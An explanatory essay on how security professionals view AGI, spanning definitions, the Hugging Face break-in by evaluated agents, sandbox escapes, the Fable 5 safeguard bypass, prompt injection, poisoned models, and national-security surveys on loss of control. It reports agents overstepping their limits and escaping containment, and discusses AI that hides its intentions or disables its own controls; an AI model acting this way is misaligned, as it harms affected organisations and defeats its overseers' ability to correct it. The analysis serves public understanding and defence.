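# Should security professionals be concerned about artificial general intelligence now?

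## What does AGI mean to a security team?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Both terms come from outside security, but they have entered its debates because a machine that can do most intellectual work could presumably also break into computers, working around the clock in thousands of copies. Security professionals disagree about how much attention this deserves now. Some want to start preparing, while others point to the phishing emails and stolen passwords that already fill their working day. Much of the disagreement is about what AGI means.

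### What a security team does

A defender is anyone whose job is to protect computer systems, from a member of a company's two-person security team to an analyst in a national agency. In a larger organisation, the security team reports to a chief information security officer (CISO), who also controls the security budget.

A security team's work starts with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how, and what they could gain. A regional hospital's threat model might list a criminal gang that encrypts patient records for ransom, and a vandal who floods the appointments website with traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked devices that an attacker controls remotely. It probably would not list a foreign intelligence service, which a jet engine maker would put near the top of its own.

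Attackers commonly get in by tricking a person or using a software flaw. The usual trick is phishing, in which the attacker sends a message posing as a trusted sender and asks for a password or a click. A software flaw that could let an attacker in is called a vulnerability, and a working method of using it is called an exploit. Defenders use measures called controls against both phishing and exploits. Patching means installing the maker's fix before somebody exploits the flaw. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough. Network segmentation divides a network into compartments, so that an intruder who takes over a receptionist's laptop cannot reach the payroll database from it. Monitoring means collecting records of network activity and looking for anything that does not belong.

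All of this costs money or staff time, and a CISO usually has a fixed annual budget. Teams therefore rank their problems by risk, commonly calculated as likelihood times impact. If a firm estimates a 5% yearly chance of a ransomware attack that would cause $4 million in damage, the risk is $200,000 a year. A control that halves the chance removes $100,000 of that risk, so it is worth buying for $60,000 unless the same money would remove more risk elsewhere.

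AGI risk is hard to calculate as likelihood times impact. The impact could be very large, but there is no record of past incidents to count, and forecasts of AGI's arrival range from "already here" to decades away. Depending on which forecast a team uses, AGI either outweighs every other item in the budget or counts for almost nothing.

### Which AGI?

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. That paper was about military technology, as Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues note in *Position* (2023), so the term was linked to security from the start. Its meaning has changed since, and Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine existing definitions before offering their own.

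"Levels of AGI" rates AI systems on two dimensions, generality and performance. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do. Performance is how well it does them compared with people who have the relevant skill. The performance levels are Emerging (about level with an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (90th), Exceptional (99th) and Superhuman (better than everyone). According to the paper, a system that is Competent at most cognitive tasks best matches many earlier ideas of AGI, though not all of them. A system that is Superhuman across the same range is superintelligence.

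*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, using tests adapted from those designed for people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, scored 57% overall and zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

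OpenAI's own charter sets the bar by work. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Whether GPT-4, released in 2023, counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. That year Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford declared that AGI had arrived because models of GPT-4's generation could do things nobody had directly trained them to do, as Musser recounts in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. On the DeepMind scale, Morris and colleagues placed the leading models of that autumn at Emerging, the lowest of five levels of AGI. OpenAI's charter definition corresponds to Exceptional, three levels higher, so by that definition GPT-4 was nowhere close. Hendrycks and colleagues later gave GPT-4 a score of 27%, about a quarter of the way to AGI.

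Models have improved, but experts still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that current models qualify. The psychologist Gary Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that it is a mistake to treat high test scores as flexibility in the real world. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might look back on "this model" as the moment of AGI's creation. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that he did not tie the claim to any definition or test. The AI researcher Toby Walsh was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI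 era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

The effect of supporting software on Astra's score is more useful to a defender than the disputed label. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard supporting software, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. AGI Society reports that the same model scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Attackers can choose their supporting software too, so a defender who wants to know what they could do with a model has to assess the model and software together. More generally, Burnell and colleagues recommend testing AI systems together with their tools.

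The AGI label has other weaknesses as a warning. Definitions compare systems with different groups of people. Burnell and colleagues propose adults with at least a secondary education, and the median member of that group cannot break into a corporate network. The DeepMind scale uses people who have the skill in question, which for network intrusion means people who do it for a living. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave specialised know-how out of their score, so a model could reach 100% without anyone having checked whether it can hack, and a model far short of 100% might be very good at it. Their definition also leaves out the capacity to act autonomously, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). That capacity is a large part of what would distinguish a system that carries out attacks itself from a tool that human attackers use.

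An AI system also doesn't need to be general to be dangerous. Musser observes that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow. A system could likewise be superhuman at finding software flaws while failing at most other things.

You Mon Tsang, who runs the software company ChurnZero, says in SecurityWeek's *AI and Cybersecurity* that the definition of AGI doesn't matter. That is about half right for a security team, which has little reason to care whether a given model counts as AGI but good reason to care what someone warning about AGI means by it. Many copies of a system as capable as a median professional would bring more of the attacks that defenders already know. Superintelligence, which Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) describe in *From AGI to ASI* as more capable than large organisations of people, would be an opponent unlike any that an ordinary company has had to plan for.

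### Three concerns under one word

Warnings about AGI and security tend to run together three concerns that belong in different threat models.

One thing AGI means to a security team is that people will attack with very capable AI. In November 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that it had discovered a largely automated attack by a state-sponsored group linked to China, a case that SecurityWeek cites. The attackers in such cases and their aims are the same as before, but AI lets them work on more targets at once, move faster and succeed with less skill. Existing controls still apply, though they have to work faster.

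Another concern is that AI systems will act as intruders without anyone telling them to. This is mostly about AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Threat models don't cover this well because the usual questions about who the attacker is and what they want assume a person with a motive, whom the police might arrest or a bank might refuse to pay. An agent may also start out inside the network, with passwords its owner gave it. Agents can also cause milder problems without breaking in. Marcel Folaron, head of the AI company Cochat, told SecurityWeek that they can "drift" into actions that technically follow their instructions but produce results nobody intended.

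The remaining concern is theft. A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, on a public message board. This was a leak rather than a break-in, and LLaMA was not AGI, but nobody could undo the release. A more capable model would be more valuable to a thief. Few organisations hold the weights of such models, so theft is an acute concern for AI developers and the data centres that serve them, but close to irrelevant for most other organisations.

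All three happened before Brockman's announcement about Astra, so a defender can take any of these concerns seriously without believing that AGI exists or is close. More capable AI would make each of them worse, but by different amounts and for different organisations.

### What already fills the week

Against these stand the near-term AI threats, meaning harms from AI systems that exist now. SecurityWeek's Kevin Townsend put together an inventory from interviews with dozens of practitioners. Most of them sell security or AI products, so their claims about how fast everything is getting worse call for a discount. How the attacks work is not in much doubt:

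- AI-written phishing: a language model digests a target's social media posts and drafts a fluent, personal lure, free of the spelling mistakes that used to give such messages away.
- Deepfake fraud: software clones a face or a voice, and the criminal then rings the finance department as the chief executive and asks for an urgent transfer.
- AI-found software flaws: a model proposes ways in which a program might fail, tries them, and links odd behaviour to known kinds of vulnerability, which shortens the time defenders have to patch.
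- Self-varying malware: a model rewrites a malicious program a little for each victim, so that scanners looking for a known pattern miss it.
- Prompt injection: an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read, and the agent carries them out as though its owner had written them.
- Over-privileged agents: a company gives an agent wider access than its task needs, so a single error or hijacking reaches everything the agent can touch.
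- Shadow AI: employees use AI tools that the security team does not know about, and confidential data goes to outside companies with no record of it.
- Poisoned models: an attacker tampers with a freely available model and waits for somebody to download it and run it inside a company.

Some of the worst damage in AI security has required very little intelligence from the AI. In 2025, attackers stole access tokens, the digital keys that let one program into another, belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies connect to their customer records. They used the tokens to compromise more than 700 organisations, according to SecurityWeek. Drift's access gave the attackers a way in, and a security team that kept a list of its connected software and restricted each program's access would have limited the harm.

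Security teams still have to install patches, reset passwords and read alerts. The few people who do this work are usually the ones who would also have to write a plan for AGI.

### The question for this year

Security professionals use the term FUD, short for "fear, uncertainty and doubt", for exaggerated warnings, which often come from someone selling a product. Talk of AGI can sound a lot like FUD. Yichuan Zhang, who runs the AI company Boltzbit, told SecurityWeek that AGI would be "the ultimate zero day event", a zero-day being a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix exists. In the same article, Zhang says most researchers think true AGI is decades away. These statements don't help a CISO decide what to buy. But a self-interested warning can still be correct, and the industry's habit of dismissing FUD is not evidence about AI.

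For a security team, the main question about AGI is whether the prospect of it should change what the team does this year, compared with what present threats already require. The answer may be different for a laboratory that stores the weights of a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, than for a hospital with two people on its security team. Concern about AGI affects an organisation's security only if it changes what the organisation buys, whom it hires, what its AI agents can access or how it plans for emergencies. Whether AGI is possible, important or frightening is too vague a question for someone with a budget to settle.

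## How did AGI become an argument within cybersecurity?

AI safety researchers were quoting security professionals for years before many security professionals took an interest in AGI. They borrowed the phrase "security mindset", which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized, to describe looking at a thing and seeing how to abuse it. *Security Mindset*, a page on the forum LessWrong, reproduces Schneier's best-known example. SmartWater is a liquid carrying a code linked to its owner, and people paint it on their valuables to prove ownership after a theft. Schneier thought of painting it on somebody else's valuables and calling the police.

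### A mindset on loan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has long warned that AGI could wipe out humanity. He used Schneier's phrase "security mindset" in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a dialogue in which Coral, a security professional, explains to Amber, a philanthropist, why secure software is so hard to write.

Coral begins by calculating that a program accepting one kilobyte of input can receive 2 to the power of 8,000 different inputs, roughly a 1 followed by 2,400 zeros. If a googol of them (a 1 followed by 100 zeros) made the program misbehave, random inputs arriving at a billion a second would not hit one before the end of the universe, but an intelligent attacker who understood the program might find one. Years of running without trouble are therefore poor evidence that a program can withstand someone looking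 for a flaw.

Most programmers respond by imagining attacks and blocking each one, which Coral calls "ordinary paranoia". They worry that an intruder will read the password file, so they hide it, then encrypt it, then hide the key. But the computer must still be able to recover the passwords, and an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. Coral would store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can calculate from the password but can't convert back. At login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the results, so an intruder who reads the file doesn't get any passwords to type in. Unlike the first design, this one doesn't depend on the assumption that nobody can read the disk. Coral uses "security mindset" to mean removing such assumptions rather than trying to outguess attackers.

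Yudkowsky then steps out of the dialogue to apply this to AGI. He had once proposed measuring how fast an AI system was improving itself, and the other person thought rapid improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that no designer should have to guess. The system should suspend itself after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, whether that improvement took a year or a millisecond. It should also wait for an operator's approval before using any new ability, so that nobody has to reach a stop button in time.

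Defenders would recognise that last idea as allow-listing, which means blocking everything except what somebody has approved. But Yudkowsky was advising people who might build an AGI. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks about a system so new that its makers would have to invent their own best practices. Corporate security teams in 2017 were not building such systems and had little reason to read either essay.

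### 2023: somebody else's problem

In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Elon Musk and many other technologists signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Jess Parnell, CISO of the security company Centripetal, said in BetaNews' *Why the cybersecurity industry needs to re-frame the AI debate* that such statements play on people's fears and that AI "is not capable of original thought". Parnell preferred the term "augmented intelligence", meaning tools that take over an analyst's basic tasks. If employees started using unfamiliar parts of the network after a merger, for example, an AI tool would probably flag them as intruders, whereas a human analyst would know about the merger.

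The point about context was good, but the claim about original thought has not held up well. By March 2026, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, was describing a flaw that an AI system had found in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. People had overlooked it for years, and Stamos wasn't sure how a human could have found it.

Other CISOs were sorting their worries in a similar way. *Navigating AI*, a 2023 World Economic Forum article by Bindslev, Bouckaert and Rohland, drew on conversations with CISOs to separate immediate concerns from long-term ones. The long-term concerns were loss of control over AI systems, AI goals that conflict with human values, and competition with AI for resources. The article called discussion of these risks essential, then turned to the problems CISOs already faced. Attacks were becoming cheaper to launch,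 employees were leaking confidential data, as Samsung engineers had done by pasting source code into ChatGPT, and nobody could fully explain how the models worked. All of this cost money. The CISOs were setting up working groups, training staff and making employees disclose which AI tools they used.

That was a sensible list of jobs for 2023. Its weakness was to treat loss of control as a long-term problem. Three years later, agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack it. The loss of control was small and survivable, but it happened within the planning cycle of many large organisations.

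A few people in security were already following the AGI debate. In *A Collection of Thoughts and Predictions About AI (June 2024)*, Miessler (2024) worked through the essays of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought AGI plausible by 2027. In 2025, Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking AI models, argued in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* that people who worry about AI's present harms should see "AI doom" as mostly the same worry taken one step further. He wanted both camps to agree that things might go badly before they argued about how badly.

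Incidents probably did more than essays to change minds. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes several from that summer. In July, Ukraine's computer emergency team found Russian malware that used a language model to generate its next commands during the attack. In August, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to automate an entire extortion campaign, from breaking into networks to working out how much money each victim could pay. These were attacks by people with better tools, the form of AI threat that security professionals find easiest to accept.

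### 2026: the tone changes

Early in 2026 Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led both the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command, went further. He described to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* a security scenario in which a non-government group loses control of its AI agents, and the agents attack a poorly protected water or food supplier. Nakasone had made his career in military intelligence, although he had also joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

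Stronger warnings came in March at RSAC, an annual conference that drew 43,000 people to San Francisco. For *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) interviewed Stamos there with Kevin Mandia, founder of the breach-investigation company Mandiant, and Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command. The three interviewees expected two to three years of upheaval.

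They reasoned that AI had made finding software flaws almost trivial, while fixing them still took people and time. Each new generation of models might find hundreds more flaws in the same widely used programs, so unfixed flaws would pile up, and a single attacker could make work for millions of defenders. Stamos said AI companies already knew of thousands of flaws that they lacked the capacity to check or patch. In March, defenders still had some protection because AI could not yet reliably turn a flaw into an exploit that gets past the protections in modern processors. Stamos expected that to last "maybe six months or a year".

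Stamos compared what was coming to EternalBlue, an NSA exploit that leaked in 2017. Others used it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging attacks on record. Exploits of that quality are rare because they are hard to make. Once freely available models catch up with the best American ones, he said, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" will have the abilities of an elite researcher.

Stamos also spoke of "superintelligent bug-finding machines". The word "superintelligent" comes from the AI safety debate, but security professionals and AI safety researchers now meant different things by it. Stamos used it more narrowly, for a system that is superhuman at one task. He and Mandia mainly feared what attackers would do with such systems.

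The difference had practical consequences in June. In April, Anthropic had given only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. When it then released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, the Trump administration moved to restrict access to Fable 5 and its sibling, Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, the reasons included fear of Chinese access and a call from Amazon's chief executive, whose company had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Stamos organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it.

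So in June, people who had predicted a disaster from AI bug-finding in March were demanding more access to it. These positions are consistent, because if flaws come to light faster, defenders need the same models to find and fix them faster. The trick Amazon found reportedly got Fable to write "proofs of concept", small demonstrations that a flaw is real, which defenders use all the time to decide what to patch. People in AI safety see a dangerous capability as a reason to slow down or restrict release. Many defenders expect attackers to get the capability anyway, so they think a restriction mostly takes it away from their own side. That argument is strong while comparable models are available elsewhere, but much weaker for a model well ahead of anything attackers can obtain.

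Official warnings had caught up with those at RSAC. Regan (2026) reported in *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* that, later in June, an international alliance of intelligence agencies warned that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. Geller (2026) wrote in *How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference* that it was hard to overhear a conversation about anything except AI at Black Hat, the hacking conference held in Las Vegas each August. OpenAI presented new details of the Hugging Face attack. Attendees also discussed models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had escaped their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test software. Geller found that everyone wanted to know what AI would do to their business, but few people had clear answers.

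Then in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Much of the profession recoiled, including people who had spent the year warning about AI-assisted attacks. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, who leads threat intelligence at the security company SentinelOne, thought the recent escapes by AI agents worth taking seriously, but he complained to Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, of "cybersecurity being used essentially as an excuse for these AI doomer arguments". When an Anthropic researcher resigned over fears of runaway AI, security experts in Hall's *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* similarly argued that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight rather than panic. By October, *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be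 Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026) described two communities that disagreed over how to control AI and who gets to judge it safe.

The scepticism was never unanimous. Brenner (2026), in *AI Security Risks*, rejected the botnet scenario but recommended posts by two well-known figures whose wording differs slightly from that of the other sceptics. Jen Easterly, former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), addressed "my beloved cybersnarkosphere", an affectionate dig at sarcastic colleagues. Miessler wrote about a "slow path to AI takeover". A slow takeover is a different claim from Amodei's sudden one, and showing that no botnet could hold the internet does not refute it.

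### A long memory for false alarms

The recoil drew on an older complaint about sales tactics. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who left IBM in 1970 to build competing machines, popularised the phrase "fear, uncertainty and doubt" (FUD) to describe what IBM's sales staff instilled in his customers. People in the security industry soon used the term often.

In early 1992, newspapers warned of Michelangelo, a virus set to wipe hard disks on 6 March. John McAfee, who sold antivirus software, said it might have infected as many as five million computers. Reports afterward put the damage at perhaps ten or twenty thousand machines. A year earlier, the security writer Winn Schwartau had told the US Congress to expect an "electronic Pearl Harbor". Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense, revived the comparison in October 2012 while urging Congress to pass a security bill. He warned of a "cyber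 Pearl Harbor" in which attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals and contaminate city water supplies.

No such attack has come, but serious attacks of other kinds have. In 2016 somebody used Mirai, a botnet of hijacked cameras and video recorders, to disable a company that helps browsers find websites, which made Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day. A year later NotPetya halted ports and factories around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by the White House's estimate. Anyone who had dismissed all talk of catastrophic cyberattacks as FUD would have been badly unprepared for NotPetya. Planning for poisoned reservoirs would not have helped much, but network segmentation and prompt patching would have.

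That experience left the profession distrustful of dramatic scenarios, as its jokes show. In a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Mickens on Security*, the computer scientist James Mickens compares the threat models in academic papers to the script of a deranged soap opera. In the real world, he writes, "you're either dealing with Mossad or not-Mossad", referring to Israel's foreign intelligence service. In his view, a good password and some care with strange emails will probably be enough against anyone except Mossad, against whom nothing will work.

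Taken seriously, the joke implies that organisations should spend nothing on defending against an opponent they cannot stop. Superintelligence would be such an opponent, as Mossad is in the joke, and many CISOs treat it that way. But this rule works only while other attackers lack Mossad's abilities. Stamos predicted at RSAC that ordinary criminals would soon acquire some of them. Most organisations would then have to defend themselves against attackers in the large middle ground that Mickens leaves out.

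Schneier's *Psychology of Security* (Schneier on Security) describes how people misjudge risks. They exaggerate risks that are spectacular, rare, unfamiliar, sudden or beyond their control, and play down risks that are common, long-term or slow to develop. Sceptics can place an AI takeover in the first group, but a gradual loss of control over increasingly capable systems fits the second just as well. The guide therefore can't settle whether people exaggerate or play down the risk of AGI, but it does explain why each side is so confident that the other has made a familiar mistake.

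False alarms also weaken the case of people who believe in the danger. Brenner objected that the botnet scenario leaped from one disturbing incident to the conquest of the internet, which gives opponents an easy reason to dismiss the whole warning, including the part supported by evidence.

### Attack paths and trend lines

Hackers have a motto, "PoC or GTFO", which means roughly "show us a working proof of concept or go away". Greg Notch, chief technology officer at the security company Expel, applied it when he told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that people can invent endless science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates". Security professionals want an attack path, the sequence of steps an intruder takes to get from outside to the thing worth stealing.

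Demanding an attack path is also useful in practice, because each step in the path is a place where a defender can put a control. If the path runs from a phishing email to a receptionist's laptop and on to the payroll database, then multi-factor login, better monitoring or segmentation could each break it. A warning with no steps gives the security team nothing to act on. The demand also protects buyers, since a vendor who can't explain how an attack would work probably can't explain how the product would stop it.

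Even so, the profession does not follow its own motto consistently. Some programming errors let input spill into parts of a computer's memory where it doesn't belong. Attackers have exploited these errors so often that careful teams fix every one they find, without waiting for a demonstrated exploit. AI safety researchers make a similar argument when they cite the record of AI capabilities and ask for action before a demonstration. The comparison holds only in part, because decades of real break-ins support the rule about memory errors, and nobody has a comparable record for AI systems that slip out of control.

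Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a harsher verdict on the sceptics. A defender who asks for the attack path and prepares to block it is practising ordinary paranoia, while someone with the full security mindset would ask what happens if a reassuring assumption is wrong. This criticism is partly right, because a safety plan that assumes AI agents will always need expensive data centres has a weak point. But Yudkowsky was writing about design, where removing an assumption can be as simple as storing hashes of passwords instead of an encrypted password file. A hospital's security team inherits thousands of machines that it did not design and cannot rebuild. Removing each assumption costs money, and there is always another one to question. The mindset works best for the companies that build and run the agents, since they can still choose the design.

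Trends count for more in AI safety because of the worry that there may be no second chance. Security professionals learn from failure. Somebody breaks in, investigators reconstruct how, the software's maker issues a patch, and other organisations install it before they are attacked the same way. This works only if the victims survive and still control their computers. If an AI system were more capable than everyone trying to stop it, people might be unable to recover from the first serious failure. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes a hypothetical population of highly skilled people on another planet, huge and growing fast, who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. It argues that anyone who would worry about them should worry about an equally large set of AIs without bodies.

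Security professionals tend to object that the imagined population arrives all at once. Real AI systems arrive in versions, and the early ones fail in small, recoverable ways that people can study. The two professions' most important disagreement is probably about whether that will continue. If dangerous failures start small, investigation and patching will work on AI as they have elsewhere. But if a system could hide its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed, the small failures might never appear, or might stop just before the large one.

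The Hugging Face attack can support both readings. Sabin notes that OpenAI's agents broke out during a hacking test before release, with their safety filters switched off. Many security professionals therefore see it as a containment failure with known remedies. Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, told Johnson that these include monitoring what agents do, limiting their permissions, detecting odd behaviour and building stronger safeguards into the systems. AI safety researchers see agents doing something nobody had asked for, in a year when each new model was more capable than the one before.

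Yudkowsky's dialogue describes how companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own, because they assumed replies would go nowhere. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the replies, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Good security people try to eliminate even failures that seem harmless, because they can't always tell which ones are harmless. By the security profession's own standard, then, an escape during a test deserves a thorough repair, even from people who think talk of AI takeover is nonsense.

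Hartman's remedies and Yudkowsky's allow-list are also similar, since both would restrict what an AI agent can do without approval. The professions disagree more about forecasts than about what to do with today's agents.

### Who gets to brief the senators

In mid-September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra briefed US senators on the dangers of AI at the invitation of Senator Bernie Sanders. Hinton helped pioneer the technology behind today's models, Tegmark is a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Cotra is an AI safety researcher at the evaluation group METR. The briefing annoyed Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. In *Secure What Is Already Here*, Lee (2026) wrote that none of the three had spent a career in cybersecurity, forensics (reconstructing what happened in a break-in) or incident response.

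Lee thinks AI safety and cybersecurity "look identical when described badly". AI safety defines how a system should behave, while cybersecurity tests the system, its sandbox and the controls around it. Lee compares this to a teenager learning to drive, where AI safety teaches the rules of the road and cybersecurity checks that the seatbelts, engine and brakes work. When a model lies to its operators or breaks out, Lee considers it "an incident to investigate, not a personality quirk to study", and wants people trained in evidence to establish the timeline, contain the damage and add up the cost.

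The analogy is useful, but it assumes that the brakes work no matter who is driving. AI safety researchers worry most about a driver who learns how the brakes work and disables them, which neither driving lessons nor a routine inspection would catch. Lee's point about investigation still holds, since a system that tampers with its own controls leaves evidence, and finding it takes forensic skill.

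Lee was right about that briefing, but his complaint doesn't apply to Congress as a whole. On 4 June a House subcommittee had heard from Sandra Joyce, who runs threat intelligence at Google, and Jack Cable, chief executive of the security company Corridor (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). Nick Leiserson, a cybersecurity policy specialist, later testified to two more House subcommittees about recent cyber incidents and asked for leadership to "weather the coming storm" (Institute for Security and Technology, *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026). Lee also acknowledged that Cotra had helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack, and that Anthropic employs experienced attackers to test its models. Congress seems to have had one set of sessions about AI and hacking and another about AI and human survival, so lawmakers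 who attended only one set would have heard from only one profession.

Lee also questioned whether anyone believes the predictions of doom. Hinton had called a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "not unreasonable", and Lee asked who was cashing out a retirement account, reasoning that if nobody is, nobody really believes the number. This test is weak because someone who accepts the 10% figure also expects a 90% chance of needing a pension, and early withdrawal usually means paying a penalty. We should expect people who believe the figure to keep saving and also to do a good deal of work on preventing the disaster.

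### Who gains from alarm

Each side suspects the other of having a commercial motive, and both have grounds. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) sets out the usual accusations against AI companies: that calling their products dangerous makes the products sound powerful, that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms, and that allowing only a few trusted companies to build something so dangerous would rid those companies of competitors.

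Alexander considers all of this clearly false. He argues that AI experts outside the companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power at 10% or more. Many company leaders also gave the same warnings before they had companies. That is good evidence that the general fear is sincere, but much weaker evidence for any particular warning, because a sincere person can still exaggerate and a company can profit from a belief it honestly holds. In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies declared in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Several of the signatories sell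 both the models that make such attacks easier and tools to defend against them.

The security industry also has a commercial stake in this debate. At RSAC, Otto observed, companies pitched AI products for every conceivable problem while industry leaders warned of disruption from the same technology. Mandia's warning about AI agents drew on agents built by his new company, Armadin, so he is well informed but also has something to sell. Stamos was chief security officer at Corridor, Cable's company. Easterly became chief executive of RSAC in January, which gives her "a vested interest" in people attending, as The Register's *Jen Easterly, cybersecurity's 'relentless optimist'* (2026) points out.

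Sceptics get less scrutiny than they should. Guerrero-Saade at SentinelOne, Notch at Expel and Lee at a training institute all make a living from established controls, so "established controls can handle this" is a convenient belief for them. But a CISO who discounts both warnings and reassurances from interested parties will have hardly anyone left to listen to.

The quarrel over Fable 5 suggests that whether others can check a claim is a better filter than whether the speaker has a commercial interest. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and reported that they involved prompts for defensive work rather than mass exploitation. She has a business in the field, like nearly everyone else who spoke up, but anyone else with a copy of the findings could check her claim.

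## What do security professionals say worries them?

Stamos, Lee, Guerrero-Saade and others who argue about AGI in public are a small, vocal part of the security profession. Surveys reach more of it, but the answers depend heavily on the question. When researchers asked US national security practitioners about AGI by name, most expected it by 2032 and saw a serious chance of losing control of AI. Corporate CISOs who were asked about risks to their own organisations picked ransomware, supplier disruption and software flaws, from a list that did not include AGI.

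### When the question names AGI

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 people that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. The respondents included retired generals and former White House staff, and 87% had worked for the US government. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who worked on the report, said at its launch that her organisation had found such people very difficult to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

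The institute defined an "AGI-like" system as one with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, a higher bar than DeepMind's "most cognitive tasks". Respondents' median best guess for its arrival was 2032, and 80% expected it by 2035. They expected superintelligence about five years after that, though twenty thought it would never happen.

The institute also asked how likely it was that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and 87% of respondents said 10% or more. But the answers varied widely, with the middle half running from 15% to 75%. Respondents also disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would come before an AGI-like system, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical.

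The 33% figure was misreported almost at once. It is the median respondent's estimate of the probability that AI will escape human control within ten years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, instead states that 33% of respondents expected this to happen. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said respondents were "very confident" that it would happen, although the median respondent thought it twice as likely not to happen.

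According to the press release, the question was about AI operating beyond human control with no way to regain it. That is much worse than a few agents escaping from a test, which makes respondents' other answers puzzling. Only 26% put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050 at 10% or more, and a majority put the chance of human extinction within 50 years below 1%. Perhaps they pictured a loss of control that nearly everyone survives. Some described human oversight slowly eroding as people hand over decisions and forget how to make them. Or perhaps they answered each question without considering their other answers, as people often do in a 50-minute questionnaire.

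About 34 of the 111 national security experts surveyed put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of US leadership in AI. The press release leads with this finding as a majority, 61%, because it counts only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. Around nine of the 34 chose the same range for the risk and for their limit, so their actual estimate may have been slightly under the limit. The other 25 or so clearly thought the risk was too high, which is a striking number of experienced officials but not a majority of the sample.

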